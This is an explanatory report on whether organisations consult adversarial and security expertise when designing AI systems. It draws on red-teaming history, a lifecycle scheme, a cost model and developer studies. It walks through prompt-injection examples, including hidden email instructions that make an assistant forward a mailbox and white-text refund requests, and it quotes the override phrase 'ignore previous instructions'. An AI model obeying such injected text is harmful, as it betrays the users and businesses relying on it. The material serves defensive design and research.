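# Whether organisations are prepared for AI red teaming: who is consulted during system design, and why security input is often missing

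## What AI red teaming is and what being prepared for it means

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system in an organised way to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. The attackers are the red team, and the people who build or defend the system are the blue team. Technology companies, government agencies and universities do some version of red teaming, mostly on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

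A red team usually starts work once there is something to attack, after other people have made most of the choices that matter. Suppose a company decides to build an assistant that reads and summarises employees' email. A few people meet to decide which model it will run on, whose mailboxes it can open and whether it may also send replies. The group includes people who understand machine learning and what the customers want, but it may not include anyone who thinks like an attacker.

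Anyone in the world can put text in front of this assistant by sending an email, which an attacker could exploit. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who test AI products at Microsoft, describes a hypothetical attack in which a scammer hides an instruction in a message, the assistant obeys it as if it came from the owner, and the summary arrives with a malicious link. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. If the assistant can only write summaries, the damage is a bad link, but if it can also send mail, the same hidden instruction might make it forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The people at that first meeting determined which of these risks the company would face when they decided what the assistant could do.

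*AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, covers two kinds of attack related to prompt injection. Jailbreaks are inputs crafted to get past a model's safety training, and adversarial examples cause a model to misclassify an object with high confidence. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks, of corrupted training data and of the defences against them. It is a research speciality that many competent engineers have never studied.

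### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red meant the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures around the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers how to challenge the assumptions in a plan. In this kind of red teaming, someone argues against a plan while the commanders can still change it.

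The National Security Agency brought red teaming to computer security in the 1980s, using teams that attacked classified systems to test their defences. In June 1997 the agency played the enemy in Eligible Receiver, a US military exercise that included mock cyber attacks and involved power and communications companies. Security professionals came to distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which the defenders know that testers are coming. A red team attacks without warning, and it may also trick employees or physically enter the building.

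The generative AI field adopted red teaming quickly. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Military red teams had attacked plans, while security red teams attacked networks that were already running. AI red teams mostly followed the security teams and tested systems that were already running, and Majumdar and colleagues regard this later timing as a loss.

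The meaning of red teaming has also loosened. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines it as structured testing for flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers, which leaves little room for surprise. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used similar wording, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that testing could meet the order's definition without any adversarial attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed cases and research and found it unclear what the term covered or how it related to security practice. The problem remained in 2026, when *Comparison requires valid measurement* described automated methods that blur the line between red teaming and ordinary safety benchmarks.

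A company that reports "we red-team our models" may have hired hackers for two months or run a list of stock prompts overnight. Any survey that uses that wording will count both as a yes.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything attached to it, including the software, the data it can read, the tools it can use, the accounts it can open, and the people who rely on it. Majumdar and colleagues call testing the model "micro-level" red teaming and testing the whole system throughout its life "macro-level" red teaming. They think current practice focuses far too much on the model.

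The two kinds of test can produce different results for the same product. Bullwinkel and colleagues also sort the products they tested into models and systems, because one model can face quite different attacks in different applications. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, add that attackers do not care whether the weakest link is the AI or the ordinary software next to it. Safe components can be unsafe in combination, but with the right controls, a team can also build a secure system out of insecure parts. The second point is more useful to a designer, because many known weaknesses of AI models have no fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade with little progress, whereas a programmer can often close an ordinary software hole with a small change to the code. The email assistant's team should therefore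 probably assume that some injected instructions will get through and decide what the assistant can do when that happens.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a red team for a language model looks for a prompt that produces harmful text, while a red team for an agent looks for a sequence of inputs, across tools and sessions, that produces a harmful action. Testing one prompt at a time will miss most such sequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that systems which behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in new and more complex ones.

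### Seven stages at which someone decides something

Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and assign a red team tasks in each. For each stage, the table lists one decision that is settled then and a question that a reviewer thinking like an attacker could ask the team behind the email assistant.

| Stage | A decision it fixes | A question about the email assistant |
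|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether to use AI at all, and what the system must never do | Must it never send anything outside the company? |
| Design | The architecture and the links to existing systems | Can text from a stranger's email reach the part that sends mail? |
| Data | Which sources to collect from and who has access | Could an outsider plant messages in the training data? |
| Development | Which outside code and model files to build on | Who checks that a downloaded library is genuine? |
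| Deployment | How updates go out and how staff reverse them | If an update goes wrong, can people still read their mail? |
| Maintenance | What to monitor and when to retrain | Would anyone notice odd links appearing in summaries? |
| Retirement | Which data to keep and which to destroy | Do old mailboxes survive in logs and backups? |

The scheme is a proposal and is not based on observing projects. Real teams return to earlier stages, and a team that replaces the model during maintenance is making design decisions again. The scheme still shows how much a team decides before it has a working product. Here, "design stage" has a broader meaning than in the table. It refers to the whole period in which the team chooses the system's purpose, architecture, data, permissions and suppliers and can still change them easily. This period includes inception, design and data, and usually the beginning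 of development.

A team can spend that period getting the assistant to write good summaries, with a plan to deal with attackers afterwards. This is functionality-first design, which means building a system to do its task first and leaving security until later. It need not be careless, because a prototype that nobody wants is not worth securing.

### Who might be in the room

The people whom a team could consult notice different things.

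- Machine-learning engineers see how the model behaves: where it is accurate, where it is unstable, how training changed it. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, note that developers tend to put alignment (getting the model to behave as intended) and reproducible results first.
- Product managers know what the system is for, who will use it and when it has to ship. They are likely to spot a safeguard that makes the product useless.
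- Security engineers look at permissions, data flows and suppliers. They will ask why a summariser needs write access to a mailbox.
- Red teamers look for a route. They take a small flaw in one place and a generous permission in another and work out what the two allow together.
- Legal and policy staff see conflicts with regulation, and also the risk to the company's reputation.
- Subject experts can judge whether a harmful-looking output would do harm in practice. Sinha and colleagues suggest psychologists or sociologists for systems that may affect people's mental health, and chemists or virologists where the worry is help with weapons.
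- Users, especially those from marginalised groups, recognise harms that the others may never have met, such as misgendering or coded hate speech.

Some of these people work outside the organisation. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance through which Microsoft brings universities, independent researchers and regional experts into its testing.

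Security experts don't all have the same skills. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of red-teaming papers, 69 from computer security and 99 from AI. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weaknesses or breaking into its ordinary software. Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a firm could consult a good security engineer and still hear nothing about prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge. Critics argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that rules borrowed from computer security could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

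People's training also shapes what they think red teaming is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, judged by how many attacks succeed and how varied they are. The other two, with backgrounds in language processing, treated it as detecting inappropriate content against a fixed definition of harm. All 22 had a background in computer science and only three worked in industry, so the study cannot show the range of views inside companies. Since even this similar group disagreed, a lawyer and a penetration tester may well mean different things by "a red team exercise".

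People can also be present during design without influencing it. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites earlier research by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, who found that AI developers often confined subject experts to collecting data and gave them little part in design. In this report, "security input" therefore means only advice, requirements or objections that people trained to think about attackers give to those who decide the design. Letting a security engineer read the plan does not count if the engineer has nobody to send comments to.

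### Four questions about preparedness

"Prepared" is too vague a word to check against evidence. The following split into four questions is this reference's own.

1. Does the organisation consult people with adversarial expertise before it settles the architecture?
2. Has it named someone who is responsible for securing the model?
3. Can it test for attacks?
4. Does a finding reach someone who can change or stop the system?

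A threat model written before the design is a good sign on the first question. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and where the system is exposed. For the email assistant, half a page would be enough if it mentioned that strangers can write to the mailbox. A threat model written the week before launch may help the testers, but it comes too late to influence which permissions the system was given.

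An organisation can easily end up with no department responsible for the model, because everyone involved can reasonably believe that the job belongs to someone else. The IT security team looks after the network, the machine-learning team looks after accuracy, and an outside supplier may have trained the model. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the language model itself, through vaguely worded prompts, or to end users who cannot fully judge the risk. It adds that the ways to attack an AI agent now exceed the expertise of typical developers and users.

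An organisation's ability to test depends on people, tools and access. Tools are the easiest to obtain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists Microsoft's PyRIT, which runs attacks over many turns of conversation, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, which can test an agent in a sealed environment with its own tools. Having the tools is not enough, because the results also depend on who does the testing and what access they have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's make-up and the tools it can use change what it finds, and that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low. A clean report from two junior testers who had one week and only a chat window is therefore very weak evidence that a system is safe.

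The last question is who has the authority to act on a red team's findings. Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, identifies risks and leaves the product teams to build the fixes. Under this arrangement, remediation, or fixing the weaknesses that tests find, depends on people who have other work to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sorts findings into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. Filtering incoming mail is an immediate mitigation, while removing the assistant's ability to send mail is a structural change, which a red team can rarely order. Accepting a risk is also legitimate if the person who accepts it has the authority to do so and knows what the testers found. Some organisations force the decision with a release gate, a review that a system must pass before wider use, in which a named person or body can stop the release.

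An organisation can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. A company can employ excellent red teamers but show them each product only a week before launch, while another can hold an early security review but have nobody who can carry out a prompt injection.

Written policies may hide such gaps. Ren and colleagues use "decoupling", a term from organisational theory, for two kinds of mismatch. In policy-practice decoupling, the company's rules require a security review of every AI system, but the email assistant ships without one. In means-ends decoupling, the review is done and signed off, but the assistant still follows an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. An auditor who reads only the policy will miss both problems, and one who also counts the completed review forms will find only the first.

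## The case for and against adversarial review at the design stage

A design-stage review costs money and delays the project, so its proponents must explain why testing the finished system would not be enough. The usual argument is that some weaknesses of an AI system come from its architecture and permissions, that later patching cannot remove them, and that an organisation resists changing a design it has already paid for. If so, a team that first consults a reviewer who thinks like an attacker after building the system will learn about problems it is no longer willing to fix.

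### Weaknesses that come with the design

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) makes the technical part of the case most clearly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection properly because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. David C therefore advises designers to treat the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools they have connected to it.

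Prompt injection tests on one model show how much its vulnerability depends on where it is used. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that all 200 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

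Engineers already live with some flaws that nobody can patch. Sinha and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Instead, the industry fixes particular exploits and makes attacks more expensive. Sinha and colleagues think AI developers still have a chance to settle on secure architectures before insecure ones become equally entrenched.

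The claim that patching cannot help is now weaker, though, because a company can replace the model with a more resistant one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from attacks in public competitions. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, and in none of the cases where the model worked through software tools, the setting most like a customer-service agent. They succeeded in 9.2% of cases against the best model from another developer and in 24% to 53% against most others. The Decoder reported that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 5, resisted browser attacks in all 129 test scenarios, only months after OpenAI had conceded that the problem might never be fully solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that prevention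 is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at it in specific cases.

Such rates depend heavily on the attacks in the test. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July 2026 and 4.8% in September, after the reported benchmark had grown by 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and remain open to new ones. A company that later switches to a cheaper model may lose the improvement without noticing. A better model makes broad permissions less dangerous, but it is a poor reason to grant permissions that the system does not need.

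Managers may resist a late redesign because of the money already spent or because of the work it would require. Money already spent should not influence what a company does next, but managers who have defended a budget find that hard to accept, and red teamers describe the resulting resistance in interviews. However, a manager who refuses a redesign because it would take four months may be making a sound decision, since that work still lies ahead. Early review helps in both situations because there is little to defend and little to redo.

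### What a red team could ask before anything exists

Majumdar and colleagues propose that at inception, the first of their seven stages, red teams ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The red teams would then ask who wants the project and why, what neighbouring problems it might create, how an adversary could exploit it, and what would happen if it worked technically but failed commercially or socially.

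At the design stage, the red team asks more concrete questions about how components might interact in unintended ways, where someone could corrupt or intercept the data, what risks third-party components bring, and how users will game the system or come to trust it too much. The team should also check that the plans include monitoring and control, because these are hard to add later.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that companies miss the original point of red teaming when they test something already built. The history of military red teaming supports this, but it is unproven that earlier review gives better results, because they present no projects in which early questions prevented a failure. They also concede that their scheme requires organisational changes and tools that do not yet exist, and that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

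### A refund agent at three moments

Suppose an online shop wants a support agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. An attacker emails a complaint about a broken kettle and adds, in white text on a white background, that a manager has approved full refunds on the last ten orders.

At the design stage, a reviewer could ask whether the shop needs a language model to handle refunds. A web form that takes an order number, with ordinary code behind it, would settle many of them. If the shop wants a model because complaints are messy, the reviewer could apply a rule that David C takes from an online exchange between two developers: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A customer can ask for a refund but cannot issue one, so while the agent reads a customer's email, it should only be able to file a request. Ordinary code checks that the order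 exists, that the amount is no more than the customer paid and that the money goes back to the original card. A member of staff approves anything above $100. At this stage, adding these limits takes a paragraph in a design document. The white text may still fool the model, but the attacker can only get a request filed, and that request has to pass the same checks as everyone else's.

Just before launch, the agent has payment credentials and the shop has advertised instant refunds. The reviewer can still get a lower limit on each refund, markers that identify customer text in the model's input, and a log of failed refund attempts. David C recommends that kind of logging because attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right. A filter for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would achieve little, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. The reviewer can also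 ask the team to separate reading customer text from paying refunds, but at this stage that means rewriting the link to the payment system, building an approval screen, repeating the tests and finding staff to approve refunds, when the business plan was based on nobody having to do so. Most managers would probably take the lower limit and keep the launch date.

Unlike a bridge, software can be changed quickly after launch, so someone can switch off refunds within minutes. But the shop then has a queue of angry customers and perhaps too few support staff to deal with it, and it may never recover the money it has paid out. The reviewer now has thousands of real emails to examine, including attacks, which nobody had when the project began.

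Reviewers at the design stage can change almost anything about a system, but they have little information about how it will behave. By the time that information is available, little can still be changed. How to divide a review budget between early and late stages depends on how large these two effects are.

### When early review pays

Let *p* be the chance that the design contains a serious flaw, and *q* the chance that an early review finds the flaw if there is one. Repairing it costs *E* early and *L* late. Assume for now that late testing will find whatever the early review missed, before it does harm.

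Without an early review, the shop expects to pay *p* × *L*. With one, it pays for the review and then expects to spend *p* × [*q* × *E* + (1 − *q*) × *L*] on repairs. Subtracting the second repair bill from the first leaves

*p* × *q* × (*L* − *E*),

and early review pays when this exceeds the cost of the review. That cost should include any delay, and any useful feature that the team drops because of a threat that never appears.

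For the refund agent, suppose the figures are *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5, *L* = $200,000 and *E* = $50,000, all invented. The saving is 0.4 × 0.5 × $150,000 = $30,000, so the shop should pay at most that much for the review. The table, which also uses invented figures, changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Most the review should cost |
|---|---|
| None | $30,000 |
| The flaw does $100,000 of harm before late repair | $50,000 |
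| Without early review, 30% of flaws are never repaired, and each costs $1 million | $78,000 |
| The same 30% are never repaired, but each costs only $20,000 | $19,200 |
| The shop abandons half of such projects before late repair | $10,000 |
| Late repair costs only $60,000 | $2,000 |

Any harm a flaw causes before it is repaired adds to the cost of finding it late. Flaws that nobody ever repairs can raise or lower the cost of skipping the review. The loss may be far greater than the repair bill if attackers find them, but if nobody does, the organisation saves the cost of the repair, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will conclude that skipping the review was the right decision.

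The calculation also counts only the costs to the shop. The shop has a reason to prevent false refunds because it loses the money. If the agent leaked customers' addresses instead, much of the harm would fall on the customers, so a review could be worthwhile overall but look like a waste to the shop paying for it.

### The disputed cost of late repair

In the invented example, late repair costs four times as much as early repair. Software engineers often quote far larger multiples. In a well-known set from Roger Pressman's textbook, correcting an error costs 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. On a page urging developers to fix security problems early, the technology company Synopsys quotes a sixfold increase, citing the same IBM institute as Pressman.

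Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence behind popular claims about software, traced these figures in a *Rubric* note on the "Pressman ratios". Pressman's reference leads to 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, which was an internal training programme, not a research body. Any project data behind the ratios date from 1981 at the latest and could be as old as 1967. In another *Rubric* note, Bossavit points out that Andrew Jaquith's 2007 book *Security Metrics* cites the course notes as a "monograph", which gives them more standing.

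Other citations lead to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics*, also from 1981, which charts repair costs rising a hundredfold on large projects. Boehm used data from IBM, the Bell Labs research centre and two other companies, but the individual data points are unpublished. TechWell's *Everybody knows that the later you find defects* (2013) reports Bossavit's harsher criticism that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

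Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, reviewed this literature and tested the claim. A 2004 report on NASA projects had listed nine sources for the rising cost. They found that only one, Boehm's book, had real data from multiple projects behind it, and that four were made-up examples. For their own test, they used records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The developers had timed their work and noted the phases in which each defect arose and was removed.

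Design mistakes took little longer to resolve when they were fixed late, with a median of 11 minutes in a design review and 13 minutes in system testing. For requirements mistakes, the median rose from 13 minutes to 24, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in the testing of individual units of code. Menzies and colleagues concluded that late repairs may still take longer in some projects, but that this is not a general law.

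Their result is a good reason to stop quoting the multiples, but it is much weaker evidence about the refund agent. The records end at delivery, so they contain no repairs to systems in use. The typical project lasted about two months and had six people, roughly a quarter of the defects were in documentation, and the analysis did not separate severe defects from trivial ones. Removing payment credentials from an agent that a support department relies on would take longer than 13 minutes. Menzies and colleagues expect that bad early decisions about a basic architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, may still be too expensive to reverse.

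The teams in the study were also unusually disciplined. They all used a method with personal checklists and formal inspections by colleagues, and they removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Late repair may have been easy partly because these teams had already caught the mistakes that would have been hard to fix later. An older project, a million-line missile-defence system, is consistent with this. Its cost of fixing problems rose only slowly during implementation and testing, which Boehm attributed to the team's early work on architectural risk.

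A company therefore has to estimate *L* for its own system by working out what else would have to change along with the fix. If the fix changes only one function in the code, waiting costs little. If it also changes a contract, an advertised service or the number of support staff, late repair may well cost several times as much.

### The case for building function first

A product manager could accept the points above about attackers and still want to build first. Nobody knows yet whether customers will use the refund agent, and work spent securing a prototype is wasted if the prototype is abandoned, as many are. In the invented example, the most the shop should spend on a review falls to $10,000 if it drops half of such projects, and to zero if it drops three-quarters.

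The reviewer may also be guessing, because nobody can test attacks on a model that does not exist yet. Sinha and colleagues, who favour more security work, acknowledge that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways people do not predict, and that it is often hard to explain why afterwards. A reviewer with only a diagram will imagine some attacks that would never have worked, and the team may give up useful features to prevent them. Models are also improving quickly, so a team that ruled out an agent in February 2026 because of that month's attack rates might have made a different decision in September.

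These are good objections to a heavy review at the very beginning, but they are weaker against a light review when someone asks for real payment credentials. A prototype that runs on invented emails and pretend money can do no harm, so the shop does not need to review it. By the time someone asks for credentials, the project has survived its first test of demand, and the team has not yet built anything around the permission. Tying the review to a permission instead of a date answers most of the worry about abandoned prototypes.

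The objection that the model does not yet exist applies mainly to the few companies that train models. A shop would normally buy a model already on sale, which a red team could start attacking on the first day. Even a developer whose model is still untrained can assume that it will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and work out the consequences. For the refund agent, this reasoning leads to separating reading from paying, without anyone having to predict the model's responses. Experiments are needed to establish whether defences designed this way work as well as intended.

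The objection about rapid improvement is harder to answer, because if attack rates keep falling, some of today's restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary. But the shop can loosen them later, and raising an approval limit from $100 to $500 is much easier than taking a permission away from a system people depend on. This is a reason to start with narrow permissions even when the reviewer is unsure.

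Sometimes the product manager is right. If the agent only drafts replies for staff to read and has no access to payments or other customers' records, an early review would find little. An hour with a security engineer would probably be enough to confirm that.

### Which expertise the review needs

The choice of reviewer affects *q*, the chance of spotting the flaw. If that chance is one in ten instead of one in two, the $30,000 limit falls to $6,000.

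Sinha and colleagues treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. The table shows, stage by stage, how the gaps between the two fields' published papers apply to the refund agent.

| Part of the work | Cyber papers | AI papers | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope and likely attackers beforehand | Covered | Absent | Who would gain from a false refund, and how much? |
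| Scanning the system and analysing its weaknesses | Covered | Absent | Which other programs can reach the payment system? |
| Breaking in through ordinary software | Covered | Absent | Could someone steal the agent's payment credentials? |
| Attacking the AI component | Absent | Covered in every paper | Can an email talk the model into a refund? |

The preparation in the first row matters most for design, because it doesn't require a working system. Cyber red teams describe particular attackers' goals, resources and usual methods, then look for the easiest route those attackers could take. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for often skipping this step. Some research on jailbreaks, for instance, measures how often a model gives out forbidden information but doesn't consider whether an attacker could find it with a web search.

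A cyber specialist can make the opposite mistake. David C has met many security professionals who assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection. Such a reviewer might tell the shop to clean the incoming emails and consider the problem solved. That would be sound advice for a database, but someone who knows adversarial machine learning would expect the cleaning to fail sometimes. They would also consider attacks with no close equivalent in ordinary software, such as planting misleading examples in the data the shop later uses to train the agent.

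Cyber specialists also have established practices for reporting the flaws they find. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A reviewer who follows such reports can warn an organisation about a supplier's model before it signs the contract.

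Few shops will employ both kinds of specialist, but they can bring each in for a day to review the design. Someone who helps shape the design may be too close to it to attack it well later, so the shop may want someone else for the final test. The shop should also invite its own fraud staff to the design review. The simplest attack on a refund agent is an email falsely saying the parcel never arrived. It contains no hidden instruction and exploits no software flaw, and the fraud staff are most likely to know how often customers try it.

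## Controlled experiments on building for function first

The case for early review assumes that people trying to make a system work will not secure it unless someone raises the subject. Researchers have tested this assumption on programmers working alone, mostly by asking them to build password storage for a website's users.

If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals its database can read them. A safer website stores a hash of each password, a string that a computer can easily calculate from the password but cannot easily turn back into it. Before hashing, the site adds a random value, called a salt, to each password so that two users with the same password have different hashes. Programmers have known these techniques for decades, and free libraries provide most of the code needed to use them.

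### A registration page, with and without a request for security

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, paid 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn to spend up to eight hours programming the registration page of a social network. They asked ten students to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use, and did not mention security. Half of each group worked with Spring, a framework that includes ready-made code for secure password storage, and the other half had to build that part themselves. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, with 6 matching good industry practice.

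The ten students who were not asked for security all scored 0. Of the ten who were asked, seven at least hashed the passwords, and four of those scored 6. One of the other three said he stored the passwords in plain text because he was lazy.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. All five students who used Spring without being asked for security could explain hashing well in the interview afterwards, yet none of them had used Spring's ready-made code. Another student couldn't explain hashing correctly but scored 6, because the researchers had asked for security and Spring provided the code. In a pilot study, some students who had stored plain text went back to add secure storage after seeing questions about it in the closing questionnaire.

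Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the sample to 40 students, 18 of them from the original 20. Again, none of the 20 students who were not asked for secure storage stored passwords securely, and only two tried. Of the 20 who were asked, 14 tried and 12 succeeded.

The students knew they were in a study and that no real passwords were at risk. Many said they would have done better for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish a site for sharing sports photos (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). One freelancer suspected it was a study, so the researchers left him out of the statistics.

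The table shows how many people in each group at least hashed the passwords. This is a low bar, because it also counts outdated methods that attackers can break quickly.

| Group | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 students | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Extended sample of 40 students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers, first version submitted | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The freelancers, who believed the job was real, did only slightly better than the students when nobody mentioned security. Of the 30 freelancers who later said they would store passwords securely without being told, 14 had first submitted an insecure version.

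*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that 36 company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and made better technical choices than either students or freelancers. Asking for security still made a significant difference. These developers knew they were taking part in research, but that may not matter much. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that freelancers behaved similarly when the researchers repeated the photo-site job openly as a study. The pattern also appeared when 44 freelancers reviewed someone else's insecure code instead of writing their own.

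### What happens to a requirement that nobody states

The students who were not asked to store passwords securely gave various reasons for leaving security out. Eight of the 20 in the larger sample did not realise that passwords needed hashing and salting. Three said that making the page work was more important, and two said that security was not part of the task. In the first study, one student expected that a real company would have someone else who understood security. Several freelancers thought the client should have put security in the job description. A client with no technical background could just as reasonably expect a programmer to know how to store a password, in which case neither would bring up security.

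People who think of security themselves may also be more likely to give up on it if nobody has asked for it. Both students who tried to store the passwords securely without being asked gave up, while 12 of the 14 who tried after being asked finished. This is weak evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant after Naiakshina and colleagues corrected for running several tests.

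In the freelance study, eighteen participants submitted insecure code and then received a message asking them to store the passwords securely. Twelve switched to hashing, and the typical participant took about three hours to send a new version. This fits the finding that late repairs are often quick, at least while nothing else depends on the code. But the supposed client first had to open the database and notice the plain-text passwords.

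Asking for security could also cost more. One freelancer wanted another €20 to add it. When the offer was €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job with a security requirement, compared with 12 of 18 without one. A manager who leaves security out of a specification may therefore get cheaper bids for what looks like the same work.

Even an explicit request was often not enough. Of the 13 freelancers who responded to it by hashing the passwords, five used a bare version of MD5, an outdated method, and scored 1 out of 7. Only five scored 6. Across the study, eight people at some point used Base64, which only rewrites text in another alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. One of them thought it would be very hard to decrypt. The client's request made people try, but someone with security knowledge was needed to judge which solutions were good.

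### From a password to an AI system

These experiments are good evidence that programmers treat the written task as the whole task, but weaker evidence of how often a company building an AI system will forget security.

The size of the task seems to affect whether programmers think about security. Naiakshina and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Acar and colleagues, in which 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub wrote a short function for storing passwords. Nobody asked them for security either, but only 17.4% stored the passwords in plain text. Those programmers had more experience than the students, so the comparison is rough. Still, someone who spends ten minutes on a password function is probably more likely to think about protecting the password than someone who has been struggling with a database connection for hours. An AI project has many more such distractions,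 which might make the neglect of security worse.

However, company developers have colleagues, code reviews and sometimes a security department, while the students worked alone in a laboratory. *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies* (Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina, 2024) cites earlier evidence that the corporate environment strongly influences how developers handle security. The low scores of students and freelancers are therefore a poor estimate of what companies do. The benefit of asking for security is more likely to carry over to companies, because it appeared in every group.

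Prompt injection also differs from secure password storage in that it has no known solution. Programmers can copy a secure way to store passwords from a website, as all 12 successful students in the larger sample did. Asking the team behind the email assistant to "make it secure" would tell them little about whether the assistant should be able to send mail. They would need someone to work out what an attacker could do with each permission, and the experiments provided no one to do this.

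### Coding assistants and the prompting gap

Many programmers now ask an AI assistant to write code like this. The assistant may add security measures the user forgot to request, or write only what the user asked for.

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 80 freelancers in four groups: one received no special instructions, one had to use an AI assistant, one had to store the passwords securely, and one had to do both. Asking for security significantly improved the results, and telling people to use AI as well did not weaken this effect. Participants who used AI while concentrating on security also scored higher than those who did not use it. The assistants helped when participants had been asked for security, but they were not a substitute for asking.

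A smaller laboratory study by the same researchers shows how the advice gets lost. They watched 21 students work in 2023, with the AI assistants then available. ChatGPT mentioned a strong hashing method to one student who had asked about something else, and he copied the rest of the answer without that part. Two others received a recommendation for the same method, had trouble installing it, and asked for something that needed no installation. They got a weaker alternative, in one case without a salt, and used it. Four of the five students told to use AI and store passwords securely managed at least some hashing. The group with no instructions can't be used as a comparison, because none of its five members got the registration page to work.

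In *From Preventive to Reactive*, released in May 2026, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026 and watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each session, including the interview, lasted about an hour. The engineers could choose between adding a feature that lets users edit their profile, starting a new project, and fixing a fault that mixed up different users' files. All three tasks involved security, but the descriptions did not say so.

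None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, although many had just discussed specific security risks in the interview. (One passage of the paper gives the number as 12.) Bappy and colleagues call this the prompting gap. Two engineers later caught problems that the task had not mentioned. One, with about two years' experience, saw that the generated code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task, then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it listed several he had not thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that was still insecure. One of them admitted he would not have accepted the same code at work.

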